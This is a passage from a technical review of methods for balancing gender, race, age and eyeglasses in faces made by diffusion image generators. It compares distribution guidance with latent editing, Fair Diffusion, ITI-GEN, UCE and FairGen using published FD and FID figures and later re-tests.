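Latent editing applies Kwon and colleagues' discovery directly by shifting an image's bottleneck features toward the wanted attribute. On gender, it beat distribution guidance by a wide margin on both measures. Its FD of 0.001 is about as close to perfect as can be measured with 10,000 images, and its FID was almost 13 points lower.

Parihar and colleagues reply that the pictures show artefacts and "collapsed results", and that the method fails on several attributes at once. Their evidence for the artefacts is a figure showing faces generated from 20 starting noises. They report no ratings by people who did not know which method made each picture.

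The reply is hard to reconcile with the FID. Artefacts normally raise the score, and so does a loss of variety, because it changes the covariance of the features. The balanced reference set does not explain the result either. Distribution guidance closed 72 percent of the gender gap and improved FID by only 4.3 points. The part of FID that compares averages grows with the square of the gap, so closing the remaining 28 percent should improve the score by much less than that, and certainly not by 13 points. Either the artefacts have little effect on the Inception network's features, or the printed examples are worse than the other edited faces.

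In the first case, the FIDs in the table are weak evidence for distribution guidance too, since one cannot rely on them against universal guidance and disregard them for latent editing. *Debiasing Diffusion Models via Score Guidance* also makes the complaint about artefacts against distribution guidance, reporting noticeable ones in its images from the same generator.

The better argument against latent editing is that it was unreliable. Its FD for race was almost twice that of distribution guidance, and for glasses it left the batch more skewed than before, with about 17 percent of faces wearing them instead of 25. Latent editing applies a fixed shift without the feedback that distribution guidance has, so nothing corrects the shift when it fails to produce the attribute.

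### Two attributes and their subgroups

With two predictors used together, distribution guidance lowered FD from 0.256 to 0.075 for gender and race, from 0.292 to 0.101 for eyeglasses and race, and from 0.214 to 0.057 for gender and eyeglasses. On all three pairs, it had the lowest FD and FID of the methods tested.

The unguided FDs for pairs of attributes are averages of the single-attribute FDs. For gender and race, for instance, (0.178 + 0.334)/2 = 0.256. When guidance balanced gender and race in separate runs, the two FDs averaged 0.081, and balancing both at once did not raise that figure. For the two pairs that include glasses, the FD from balancing both at once was 1.6 to 1.8 times the average from separate runs.

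An average of this kind cannot detect missing subgroups, as in a batch of only Black women and white men. Luan, Ng and Ling (2026), in *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion*, give a formula that separates the two kinds of imbalance. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum p\log(p/q)$, which is zero when two distributions are equal. If the target $p^*$ treats the attributes as independent, the distance between the batch $\hat p$ and the target is

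$$D(\hat p\,\|\,p^*) = \sum_i D(\hat p_i\,\|\,p^*_i) \;+\; \Big[\sum_i H(\hat p_i) - H(\hat p)\Big]$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the mix of attribute $i$ alone, and $H(p)=-\sum p\log p$ is the entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread. The first sum is the imbalance of the separate attributes, and the bracket measures how strongly the attributes are associated in the batch. For a batch of half Black women and half white men, the first sum is zero and the bracket is $\log 2 + \log 2 - \log 2 \approx 0.69$. With a quarter of the batch in each subgroup, the bracket is $\log 2 + \log 2 - \log 4 = 0$.

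In the supplement to their paper, Parihar and colleagues set targets for the subgroups themselves.

| Evenly balanced subgroups | FD, no guidance | FD, sample guidance | FD, distribution guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race (4) | 0.684 | 0.436 | 0.224 |
| Gender and eyeglasses (4) | 0.636 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Gender, race and eyeglasses (8) | 0.768 | 0.496 | 0.408 |

These FDs are on yet another scale, and are probably sums of absolute differences. They can't all be Euclidean distances, because one of the supplement's figures is 1.444 and the Euclidean distance between two sets of proportions cannot exceed √2, or about 1.414. If they are sums, half of each figure is the share of images that would have to change subgroup to meet the target. By that measure, guidance cut the share from 34 percent to 11 for gender and race, and from 38 percent to 20 for all three attributes, which form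 eight subgroups.

The same tests contain the paper's best evidence on image quality. There were too few photographs for a reference set with balanced subgroups, so the FID compares the generated images with the original, skewed CelebA-HQ dataset. Guidance lowered the FID from 49.45 to between 43.94 and 45.92, even though matching the target mix should not help against this reference set and might hurt. Unless the unguided model exaggerates the skew of its training data, the improvement must come from something other than the demographic proportions.

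### Skewed targets

Distribution guidance can also target an uneven mix. Parihar and colleagues set targets of 80 percent men and, separately, 90 percent Black faces, both minorities in the generator's usual output. They describe the results as closely following the target, but the shares below, calculated from their FDs, suggest a more modest success.

| Target | Share without guidance | Share with guidance | Part of the gap closed |
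|---|---|---|---|
| 50% with glasses | 25% | 49% | 94% |
| 50% men | 32% | 45% | 72% |
| 50% Black | 17% | 39% | 66% |
| 80% men | 32% | 63% | 65% |
| 90% Black | 17% | 57% | 56% |

For men and for Black faces, guidance closed a smaller share of the gap when the target was further away. One would expect this from the update formula, because once the faces near the boundary have crossed it, the remaining faces are far from it and guidance pushes them only weakly.

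Results were similar for skewed subgroup targets. When the target was for 80 percent of faces to wear glasses, split equally between men and women, Parihar and colleagues lowered the FD from 1.1 to 0.38. When the target was for 80 percent to be Black, with the same split, they lowered it from 1.444 to 0.464, while sample guidance lowered it only to 0.756. Sample guidance also made the images worse for this second target, raising the FID from the unguided model's 49.45 to 62.48. Forcing a randomly chosen majority of faces to change race evidently damaged many of them.

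### Small batches

For gender, the FD fell from 0.108 with batches of two to 0.062 with ten and 0.049 with fifty. With larger batches, up to 200, it varied between 0.046 and 0.059 without a clear trend. Images guided in batches of two were still better balanced than unguided ones, but their FID was 60.12, worse than with no guidance. With batches of four or more, the FID stayed between about 50 and 52.

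Small batches are harder to balance for two reasons. First, a larger share of the faces has to change. If 32 percent of unguided faces are men, about 56 percent of pairs contain two faces of the same gender, and one face in each of those pairs has to change. That makes 28 changes per hundred images, against about 18 in a single batch of a hundred. A large batch also offers a choice of borderline faces, while a pair may contain none. Second, the gradient contains a factor of $1/N$. If the strength stayed at 1,500 throughout, each image in a pair received 50 times the push of one in a batch of 100, which could account for the poor FID.

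Luan and colleagues saw a similar pattern with another method on small pictures of everyday objects. Results improved as batches grew, then slowly got worse. For an even target, the best batch size was about five times the number of attribute values, which would be ten images for gender. Parihar and colleagues' figures suggest a somewhat larger number, but an operator would not need hundreds.

### Generated faces as training data

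Such a generator can fill gaps in other systems' training data. Parihar and colleagues built a deliberately imbalanced training set for a race classifier, with 10,000 white and 1,000 Black faces and equal numbers of men and women within each group. They then added 9,000 generated Black faces and trained an identical classifier on the larger set.

| Group | Accuracy, lopsided data | Accuracy, with generated faces |
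|---|---|---|
| Black women | 75.76% | 91.04% |
| Black men | 70.29% | 90.72% |
| White women | 98.96% | 97.33% |
| White men | 99.93% | 97.68% |

Errors on Black women fell by almost two thirds, and the gap between Black women and Black men nearly closed. Accuracy on white faces fell slightly. The generated faces were thus realistic enough that what a classifier learned from them applied to other faces.

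The result is weaker evidence for distribution guidance in particular. The comparison doesn't include a classifier trained with extra weight on the original 1,000 Black faces, a standard remedy that takes much less compute, or classifiers trained on faces from sample guidance or latent editing. The race labels also came from an automatic classifier. Parihar and colleagues used CLIP to label race for their predictor, and if they used it here as well, part of the gain could reflect closer agreement with CLIP.

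### An ordinary classifier on finished faces

All of these results depend on training a predictor on the generator's own features. Although universal guidance failed, Luan and colleagues showed that an ordinary image classifier can replace this predictor if it judges finished pictures instead of one-step estimates.

They treat sampling as a moving system that one can steer, a standard problem in the theory of optimal control. The generator moves each noisy image $x_t$ with a velocity $f_\theta$, and the method adds a small push $u_t$ at every moment:

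$$\frac{dx_t}{dt} = f_\theta(x_t,t) + u_t$$

Time here runs from noise to image. The aim is to find the pushes, for a whole batch of $M$ images, that minimise

$$D(\hat p\,\|\,p^*) + \frac{\rho}{2}\int \lVert U_t\rVert^2\,dt$$

where $U_t$ collects the pushes on all $M$ images. The first term compares the batch with the target, using the average of the classifier's probabilities over the finished images. The second charges for pushing, so that the images stay close to what the generator would have made anyway. A smaller $\rho$ permits stronger pushes.

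The method finds the pushes by repetition. It first generates the whole batch without any push and lets the classifier score the finished faces. It then carries the gradient of the first term backward through every denoising step. The result is a vector $\nu_t$ for each image and step, which records how a small change at that point would have altered the final mix. The pushes are then updated by

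$$u_t \leftarrow \xi\,u_t - \frac{1-\xi}{\rho}\,\nu_t$$

With $\xi$ at 0.95, each round keeps 95 percent of the old push and adds a small step in the direction that improves the mix. If the process settles, it settles at $u_t=-\nu_t/\rho$. Ten to twelve rounds were enough for faces.

The tests used 960 images per method from a diffusion model trained on FFHQ, another collection of face photographs. There were three age groups and four race groups. As a baseline, Luan and colleagues applied the same batch loss and classifier to the one-step clean estimate. The table gives the results for even targets.

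| Method | Age FD | Age FID | Gender FD | Gender FID | Race FD | Race FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.25 | 50.7 | 0.052 | 50.7 | 0.65 | 50.7 |
| Batch loss on the one-step clean estimate | 0.18 | 114.8 | 0.047 | 78.0 | 0.45 | 104.4 |
| Optimal control of the whole path | 0.028 | 48.6 | 0.009 | 48.4 | 0.038 | 45.6 |

The baseline severely damaged image quality and improved balance only modestly. Luan and colleagues chose its strength to give the best balance, and a weaker setting would have preserved more quality but left the mix closer to the original. Controlling the whole path came close to each target and slightly improved the FID. It also handled all 24 combinations of age, gender and race at once, lowering the FD from 0.308 to 0.061. A version for a flow-matching model, a close relative of diffusion models, worked about as well.

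These figures need some caution because the classifier that steers the faces also measures the result. Gradient methods can change one classifier's output without altering the face much, which an independent classifier, such as the one Parihar and colleagues used, would detect. The printed examples show visible changes in wrinkles and face shape, so the steering does more than change the classifier's output.

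A batch of ambiguous faces is a less likely explanation. Besides the average probabilities, the study reports a distance whose values correspond to whole numbers of images out of 960, so it apparently counts each face under its most probable label. If every face had scored 0.2 for "female", the average would have matched the target of 20 percent women and 80 percent men, but no faces would have been counted as women. The actual count for that target was off by only nine faces.

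Steering the mix of a batch therefore doesn't require bottleneck features. An ordinary classifier works if the gradient comes from a finished picture. The shortcut of classifying a blurry one-step estimate works poorly, and bottleneck features do better. d'Audiffret and colleagues compared the two using one guidance score for eyeglasses. The FD fell from 0.573 to 0.32 when they read the score from bottleneck features, but never below 0.489 when they read it from the one-step estimate.

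Finishing every picture adds computing time. Luan and colleagues estimate that a backward pass through the generator takes two to three times as long as a forward pass, so ten rounds of both take 30 to 40 times as long as ordinary sampling. Distribution guidance needs a single run.

Luan and colleagues did not test distribution guidance itself, so their results don't show which method gives better faces. The Stable Diffusion timings in *Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion* do allow a rough estimate of how much time training a bottleneck predictor saves. If optimal control took 30 to 40 times as long as ordinary sampling with Stable Diffusion too, each image would need about a minute, and the time saved would make up for distribution guidance's 2.93 hours of preparation after 150 to 210 images. An operator who needs fewer images, or who often changes generators, might prefer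 the ordinary classifier, which doesn't need retraining for each one.

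## Stable Diffusion with neutral prompts, compared with methods that work through the text

Stable Diffusion takes a prompt, so an operator can balance its output by changing the prompt instead of the bottleneck features. The simplest way is hard prompt search, in which half the prompts are "a headshot of a man" and half are "a headshot of a woman". Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *ITI-GEN*. They measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence from an even split, which would be 0.693 if every image had the same value for the attribute being balanced. For gender, the divergence fell from 0.343 to 0.00001, which is almost perfect balance. For eyeglasses, it fell only from 0.375 to 0.371.

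The trouble with eyeglasses comes from negation. Gallo Fernández, Matișan and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility Study of "ITI-GEN"*, point out that asking for a person "without glasses" makes glasses more likely. They instead use "eyeglasses" as a negative prompt. Classifier-free guidance normally moves each denoising step away from the prediction for an empty prompt, but with this change it moves away from the prediction for "eyeglasses". This method doesn't need training either.

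For gender, plain prompt wording is an alternative to a trained classifier and requires no training. Fair Diffusion, ITI-GEN and Unified Concept Editing (UCE) are more elaborate methods that also work through the text, and they are meant for cases that plain wording handles badly.

### Fair Diffusion: a push between two phrases

Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, leave the user's prompt as it is and add a term to the noise prediction:

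$$\bar\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s_g\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_p)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big) + \gamma(z_t,c_e)$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy compressed image, $c_p$ is the embedding of the prompt and $s_g$ is the usual guidance strength. The first two terms are ordinary classifier-free guidance. The last term, $\gamma$, pushes the image toward one phrase and away from another, and $c_e$ holds both phrases' embeddings.

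The method applies the push when the prompt contains a concept from a lookup table, such as "firefighter". The table supplies the phrases "female person" and "male person", and a coin flip determines which phrase to strengthen and which to suppress for that image. An operator who wants 70 percent women changes the odds of the coin flip. The method needs no training, but it works only for attributes that the operator can describe. Friedrich and colleagues found that instructions for non-binary gender gave fragile results.

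The test used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and more than 150 occupations, with 250 images of each. The median share of women ended up between 46 and 54 percent both for occupations that leaned male and for those that leaned female. Individual occupations varied more, partly by chance. Even if every image were equally likely to show a man or a woman, about a fifth of the occupations would fall outside that range with 250 images each. The method also failed on some prompts. For example, "A photo of the face of a dishwasher" was hard to edit, probably because the word also names a machine.

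Like sample guidance, Fair Diffusion fixes each image's value in advance and takes no account of what the image would have shown anyway.

### ITI-GEN: learning the words from pictures

Some attributes are hard to put into words. For example, there are no everyday names for six levels of skin tone that a text encoder would reliably tell apart. Zhang and colleagues therefore learn the wording from example pictures. For each value of the attribute, they append three artificial tokens to the prompt's embedding. Each token is a list of 768 numbers, so an attribute with two values requires 4,608 numbers, compared with 3.2 million weights for the linear classifiers in distribution guidance.

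Training adjusts only these tokens. It uses CLIP's embeddings of pictures and texts. For two values $i$ and $j$, let $\Delta_I$ be the difference between the average embeddings of their example pictures, and $\Delta_P$ the difference between the average embeddings of their extended prompts. With $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ standing for cosine similarity, the main loss is

$$L_{\text{dir}} = 1 - \langle \Delta_I, \Delta_P\rangle$$

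This makes the change from one prompt to the other point the same way as the change from one set of pictures to the other. A further loss keeps each extended prompt $P$ close to the original prompt $T$:

$$L_{\text{sem}} = \max\big(0,\; 0.8 - \langle E(P), E(T)\rangle\big)$$

where $E$ is CLIP's text encoder. Without it, the tokens drift away from anything resembling language, and the FID in one test rose from 60 to 78. The operator then generates equal numbers of images with each extended prompt, or unequal numbers for another target.

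Zhang and colleagues used 25 pictures for each value and trained for only about five minutes on one graphics card, because the training never runs the denoiser. They reduced the divergence for eyeglasses to 0.0002. Gallo Fernández and colleagues confirmed most of the original claims, but found that the tokens sometimes carry other features of the example pictures and could not separate gender from baldness. They also found that training time grows exponentially with the number of attributes, and that with many attributes the method has difficulty producing every combination.

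Their study also casts doubt on the FID as a way to compare these methods. ITI-GEN had a better FID (54.86) than hard prompt search with negative prompts (65.08), but people shown pairs of images side by side preferred the hard-prompt images 57 percent of the time. Gallo Fernández and colleagues suspect that the FID favours ITI-GEN because its training images, from the celebrity dataset CelebA, resemble the reference faces.

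### UCE: rewriting the layers that read the prompt

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, change the model itself. In each cross-attention layer, two matrices turn a word's embedding $c$ into a key and a value. UCE replaces each matrix $W^{\text{old}}$ with a new one, $W$, that sends the concepts in a set $E$ to new outputs $v_i^*$ and leaves the outputs for a set $P$ nearly unchanged. It minimises

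$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i - v_i^*\rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2$$

This is a least-squares problem. Setting its derivative to zero gives the answer directly, with no gradual training:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{E} v_i^*c_i^{T} + \sum_{P} W^{\text{old}}c_jc_j^{T}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_ic_i^{T} + \sum_{P} c_jc_j^{T}\Big)^{-1}$$

The inverse exists only if the listed concepts together span the whole embedding space. If they don't, one can add a small multiple of the identity matrix, which amounts to preserving every direction a little. According to *MIST* (2024), earlier edits of this kind listed 225 professions so that changing "firefighter" would not disturb the others.

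To balance the gender of doctors, UCE sets the new output to

$$v^* = W^{\text{old}}\,[\,c_{\text{doctor}} + \alpha_1 a_{\text{male}} + \alpha_2 a_{\text{female}}\,]$$

where $a_{\text{male}}$ and $a_{\text{female}}$ are the embeddings of those words. The right values of $\alpha$ differ between professions, so Gandikota and colleagues find them by trial. They generate test images, have CLIP count the men and women, adjust $\alpha$ and edit again, until the proportions are within five percentage points of the target. (As printed, their algorithm would push the wrong way unless its step size were negative.) A balanced profession then joins the list of concepts to preserve, so that later edits don't undo it.

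UCE also uses a classifier, but it applies an existing one to finished images, and only while editing the model. The edited model runs at normal speed and does not need to generate images in batches.

In their tests on 35 professions, the average gap between each gender's share and 50 percent fell from about 34 percentage points to 11. For doctors, it fell from 39 points to 10. They also found that small wording changes brought the skew back. In samples of 100 images, the prompt "person" gave 50 percent men, while "successful person" gave 88 percent.

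### Where the skew enters

*LightFair* (2025) presents evidence that much of the skew is already in the prompt's embedding. This matters for methods that correct the text, which might achieve little if the skew came mainly from the denoiser. For 80 occupations, the paper compared the embedding's distance to pictures of men with its distance to pictures of women, then generated 500 images of each occupation. Occupations with a larger gap between the two distances also had more skewed images. In a test with six occupations, the images were more skewed than the embeddings, so the denoiser seems to amplify the skew it receives.

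The training pictures also affect the result but do not determine it. Friedrich and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion's images with pictures of the same occupations in its training data. The generated images were more skewed for 56 percent of occupations, about equally skewed for 22 percent and less skewed for 22 percent.

A correction to the text acts before the denoiser can amplify the skew, while distribution guidance has to counteract the skew at every step. Text-side methods may therefore have an advantage on text-conditioned models, provided their wording controls the image well enough.

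### Gender on Stable Diffusion 1.5

Parihar and colleagues trained a new gender classifier for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and compared distribution guidance with Fair Diffusion and ITI-GEN. They used a generic prompt for a person, along with "a photo of a doctor" and "a photo of a firefighter", and aimed for an even split each time.

| Method | Person FD | Doctor FD | Firefighter FD | Person FID | Doctor FID | Firefighter FID |
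|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.317 | 0.355 | 0.235 | 72.37 | 70.11 | 71.86 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.049 | 0.072 | 0.184 | 64.79 | 67.81 | 70.12 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.227 | 0.035 | 0.036 | 71.22 | 74.37 | 68.33 |
| Sample guidance | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.097 | 70.96 | 68.43 | 70.42 |
| Distribution guidance | 0.024 | 0.015 | 0.093 | 70.69 | 67.36 | 69.41 |

Distribution guidance had the lowest FD for the generic person and the doctor, and Fair Diffusion had the lowest for the firefighter. If these FDs are simple gaps, like those for the face model, then with distribution guidance about 51.5 percent of doctors and about 59 percent of firefighters were of one gender. Distribution guidance also lowered the FID slightly on every prompt. ITI-GEN had the best FID for the generic person, which may again reflect its training on celebrity portraits.

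The classifier seems to matter more here than the loss computed over the batch. Sample guidance, which uses the same classifier, did almost as well on every prompt, with FD differences of 0.002, 0.006 and 0.004. Even with 10,000 images per method, chance alone would produce differences of about 0.007. On the face model, sample guidance left a gender gap more than twice as large. Parihar and colleagues do not explain the change. Perhaps Stable Diffusion can turn a clearly female figure into a clearly male one with less distortion because it has learned from far more varied pictures.

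Both competing methods did worse in this comparison than in their own papers. Zhang and colleagues also used a firefighter prompt, one of five in their test, and reported an average gender divergence of 0.000002 across the five. Since a divergence can't be negative, none of the five prompts can have been more than about 0.2 percentage points from an even split. Parihar and colleagues' figure for Zhang's method on the same occupation corresponds to a gap of about 18 points.

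Reusing tokens across prompts could account for part of this. ITI-GEN's tokens can be learned on "a headshot of a person" and then attached to other prompts, but Gallo Fernández and colleagues found that doing so made the images worse, although gender stayed varied. The images had FIDs of 153 for firefighters and 158 for doctors, though a reference set of ordinary portraits would raise the FID of images with helmets and white coats in any case.

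Fair Diffusion's result for the generic person is also strange, because the method closed less than a third of the gap there but about 90 percent of it for doctors. A push that was too weak for this prompt seems more likely than a lookup table without an entry for "person", which should have left the FD near 0.317. Parihar and colleagues may not have run the method as its developers intended, since they describe it as adding scaled attribute terms to the prompt, whereas the original adds a push to the noise prediction.

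The classifier used for measurement is another weakness. Parihar and colleagues found that a bottleneck classifier trained on CelebA-HQ photographs was useless for guiding Stable Diffusion, because Stable Diffusion's images look too different from those photographs. They say the separate classifiers they used to compute FD were also trained on CelebA-HQ. If they used one of these on the Stable Diffusion images, it may have misclassified some of them, most likely those with helmets. That might explain why unguided images of firefighters appear less skewed than those of doctors.

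The comparison also leaves out hard prompt search, which balanced gender about as well as ITI-GEN in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Without that baseline, the table can't show that training a classifier is worthwhile for gender. The developers of DiffLens, a rival method, later re-tested distribution guidance and got less favourable numbers.

### Race, age and the comparison with UCE

For race and age, Parihar and colleagues compared distribution guidance only with the unmodified model. The FD for race fell from 0.356 to 0.191 for doctors and from 0.423 to 0.186 for firefighters. For the age of "a person", it fell from 0.488 to 0.194. Guidance cut the FD by roughly half in each case, far less than for the gender of doctors.

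*Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Korada, Lolla and Biswas, 2025) compares classifier-based steering with UCE, using both as baselines for a new method, SelfDebias. The unmodified model's FID was 72.37.

| Attribute | FD, no guidance | FD, distribution guidance | FD, UCE | FID, distribution guidance | FID, UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.317 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 70.69 | 69.81 |
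| Race | 0.387 | 0.188 | 0.254 | 75.52 | 83.84 |
| Age | 0.488 | 0.194 | 0.238 | 78.88 | 87.82 |

The two methods are practically equal on gender. On race and age, distribution guidance came closer to the target and damaged the images less. This is the best evidence that the trained classifier outperforms a text-side method on Stable Diffusion, but the two columns probably don't come from the same experiment.

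Korada and colleagues say they copied the competing gender results from the 2024 paper, which did not test UCE, so the UCE figures must come from elsewhere. The age FDs for the unmodified model and distribution guidance are identical to those in the 2024 supplement. The guided race figure of 0.188 matches the average of the supplement's results for doctors and firefighters, 0.1885, and the unguided figure of 0.387 is close to the corresponding average, 0.3895. If they derived the race row this way, it compares distribution guidance on two professions with UCE on generic faces. They also list the result for all three attributes together as missing because no trained classifier was available, which suggests they did not run distribution guidance themselves. The FIDs for race and age do not appear in the supplement, so their origin is unclear.

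The group definitions may also differ. Korada and colleagues count four races and three age groups, while the supplement doesn't give the number of groups for these tests. If the definitions differ, an FD of 0.19 would mean different things in each.

UCE's own paper reports a less favorable result for gender. UCE reduced the gap for doctors from 39 to 10 percentage points, whereas Parihar and colleagues report that distribution guidance reduced it from 35.5 to 1.5. But UCE was balancing 35 professions in one model, where each edit can disturb the others, and its paper used CLIP to count the images of each gender.

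### The price of a classifier

Parihar and colleagues generated 10,000 images to train the gender classifier, using the prompts "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female". This was five times as many as they used for the face model. An operator has to repeat this for each attribute and each generator. Another group measured 2.93 hours of preparation on Stable Diffusion. Preparation takes about five minutes for ITI-GEN, and Fair Diffusion needs no training. The UCE edit takes less than a minute, plus the time for rounds of test images.

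The same classifier can work for many prompts. Parihar and colleagues used one gender classifier for both doctors and firefighters, although neither profession appeared in its training prompts. UCE has to edit each profession separately, and Fair Diffusion needs a lookup table entry for each.

Distribution guidance also needs access to the model's internal activations, which users of hosted image services normally don't have. The more elaborate text-side methods need similar access because they alter noise predictions, embeddings or weights, and only hard prompt search works without it.

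Distribution guidance, as published, requires a U-Net with a bottleneck, but some newer image models use transformers without one. UCE needs only linear cross-attention projections, so *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) classes it as architecture-independent among models that have them.

Memory can also limit the batch size. Gallo Fernández and colleagues could fit only eight images at a time on a 40-gigabyte graphics card, while Parihar and colleagues preferred batches of 100. Larger batches are possible. Korada and colleagues generated images in batches of 100, and because the guidance loss depends only on an average, an operator could compute the bottleneck features in small groups and combine them. But all 100 images would have to advance through the denoising steps together, and the operator would have to store or recompute the encoder's output at each step.

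Pooling requests from different users does not solve the problem unless their prompts are alike. A batch of fifty doctors and fifty nurses could meet a 50/50 gender target even if every doctor were a man and every nurse a woman.

### A memory in place of a batch

*FairGen* (Kang, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses a record of past outputs instead of balancing images within a batch. When a prompt arrives, FairGen turns it into a sentence embedding and looks for a stored cluster of similar prompts. Each cluster has its own tally of the men and women generated so far, so an excess of men among doctors can't offset an excess of women among nurses. If "computer programmer" has mostly produced men, the next programmer will be a woman.

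The steering itself uses words. A language model writes two versions of the prompt, $K_1$ with one value of the attribute and $K_2$ with the other. The noise prediction becomes

$$\hat\epsilon = \gamma\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) + (1-\gamma)\,I\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,K_1)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,K_2)\big]$$

where $c$ is the original prompt, $\gamma$ is a weight between 0 and 1, and $I$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the tally. FairGen applies this push only during the middle quarter of the denoising steps. Pushing during the first quarter left more than twice as much bias, apparently because later steps undid it.

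A tally has two advantages over the coin flips in Fair Diffusion. With ten images and a fair coin, the share of women has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, even if every push works. A tally keeps the count within about one image of the target. It can also correct a consistent error, provided it records what the images show rather than what the operator intended. Suppose a push toward "female" works nine times in ten and a push toward "male" always works. Coin flips would then average 45 percent women, while a tally would direct about 56 percent of pushes toward "female" and reach an even split. Distribution guidance makes a similar correction, but within a batch.

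Kang and colleagues tested FairGen on Stable Diffusion 2 and the larger SDXL. They wrote a benchmark of 2,000 prompts, many describing a scene, such as a labourer laying the foundation of a building. The bias scores below are for gender, with an even split as the target.

| Method | Short occupation prompts | New benchmark, Stable Diffusion 2 | New benchmark, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.798 | 0.734 | 0.730 |
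| Attribute written into the prompt | 0.637 | 0.508 | 0.483 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.523 | 0.714 | 0.452 |
| FairGen | 0.160 | 0.231 | 0.267 |

Kang and colleagues define the score as the absolute difference between the actual and target shares. With an even target, that difference can't exceed 0.5, so the scores must be on some other scale, and only comparisons within the table mean much. Each prompt had only ten images, which favours methods that keep a running count of each group over methods that choose each image's group at random. Under the stated definition, a method that chose by fair coin flip would average 0.12 even if every image matched the group chosen for it.

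Most of FairGen's lead seems to come from its steering, though. Kang and colleagues also set targets of no men and of only men, where every image gets the same push and the tally makes no difference. FairGen scored 0.272 for no men and 0.201 for only men, while Fair Diffusion scored 0.836 and 0.553. The unmodified model scored 0.482 for only men, better than Fair Diffusion, which should have been pushing every image toward "male", so something was probably wrong with how Kang and colleagues ran Fair Diffusion.

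Hard prompt search, which writes the attribute into the prompt, also did much worse in Kang and colleagues' tests than in Zhang and colleagues', even on short prompts. Kang and colleagues may have worded the attribute less directly, and the visual question-answering model they used to judge the images agreed with people about gender only 87 percent of the time. It isn't clear that these differences explain such a large gap, so hard prompt search may be less dependable than its results on headshots suggest.

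FairGen also has drawbacks. Kang and colleagues list its training time as zero, but they fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter language model to write the paired prompts. On the short prompts, an ordinary language model did nearly as well, scoring 0.203 against the fine-tuned model's 0.160. Generation took 21 percent longer than with the unmodified model. FairGen's memory also stores embeddings of users' prompts, which raises privacy concerns. Because the memory starts empty, the demographic group for the first image has to be chosen by the operator or at random.

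Kang and colleagues did not compare FairGen with distribution guidance, but FairGen removes the need for a batch. Sample and distribution guidance performed almost equally well on Stable Diffusion, which suggests that fixing each image's value in advance worsens results only slightly on such a model. An operator who already has a bottleneck classifier could therefore combine sample guidance with a tally instead of using a batch.

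### What the classifier adds

Training a classifier is easiest to justify on models without text input, where text-side methods cannot run. On Stable Diffusion, the classifier stands out mainly because it measures the mix while the images are forming. Other methods also let the user choose the proportion: Fair Diffusion uses a coin flip, ITI-GEN the number of images per prompt, and FairGen a tally. But Fair Diffusion and ITI-GEN never check whether the images match it, and UCE stops checking once the edit is finished. Continuous measurement should help most with prompts that are hard to balance. The only apparent example in the 2024 tests is the firefighter prompt, where distribution guidance left an FD of 0.093 and Fair Diffusion, without any feedback, left 0.036. Those tests used three short prompts, too few to show whether it does, and none of these studies tried distribution guidance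 on long scene descriptions like those in Kang and colleagues' benchmark.

A classifier could also learn attributes that are hard to put into words, since it needs only labelled examples. The Stable Diffusion gender test did not test this. Its labels came from the prompts "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", so the training relied on those words to produce the right images. If they do so reliably, an operator can add "male" to half the prompts and "female" to the other half, without using a classifier.

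Skin tone would be a fairer test. Zhang and colleagues used ITI-GEN to balance six levels of skin tone, with synthetic faces as examples. ITI-GEN can learn from images that Stable Diffusion did not make because it compares images only in CLIP's space. Distribution guidance uses the generator's own features, and the classifier trained on celebrity photographs failed on those features. To balance skin tone with distribution guidance, an operator would probably have to generate thousands of Stable Diffusion images and have people or another classifier label each one.

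## Re-tests by other research groups in 2025 and 2026

Most of the evidence on distribution guidance so far comes from its developers. Two other groups have since tested it as a baseline for their own methods. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested it on the P2 face model and on Stable Diffusion. D'Audiffret and colleagues (2026) ran the released code on P2. Both groups found that it balances the gender of generated faces well, but Shi and colleagues found it much weaker on age and race, and on Stable Diffusion generally.

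### The face model, counted again

With guidance, the FD for gender on P2 fell from 0.226 to 0.048 in Shi and colleagues' test and from 0.257 to 0.043 in the 2026 re-run. Both groups computed FD as a Euclidean distance, so dividing it by √2 gives the gap between the share of men and 50 percent. If guidance fell short of the target rather than overshooting it, about 47 percent of the guided faces were men in both tests, slightly closer to the target than the 45 percent in the 2024 test.

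d'Audiffret and colleagues also re-ran race and eyeglasses, using the published strength and batch size and 10,000 images per attribute. The FD fell from 0.606 to 0.182 for race and from 0.666 to 0.187 for glasses. The table converts these figures into shares and sets them beside the shares calculated from the 2024 results.

| Generated faces | 2024, no guidance | 2024, guided | 2026, no guidance | 2026, guided |
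|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 32% | 45% | 32% | 47% |
| Black | 17% | 39% | 7% | 37% |
| With glasses | 25% | 49% | 3% | 37% |

The two columns without guidance describe the same generator, but one shows glasses in 25 percent of the pictures and the other in 3 percent. The lower figure is more plausible, because only about 5 percent of the photographs in CelebA-HQ show glasses. The pictures were probably much the same in both tests, since d'Audiffret and colleagues built their reference sets in the same way as the 2024 paper, and their FIDs came within 2.8 points of the original ones without guidance and within 1.3 points with it.

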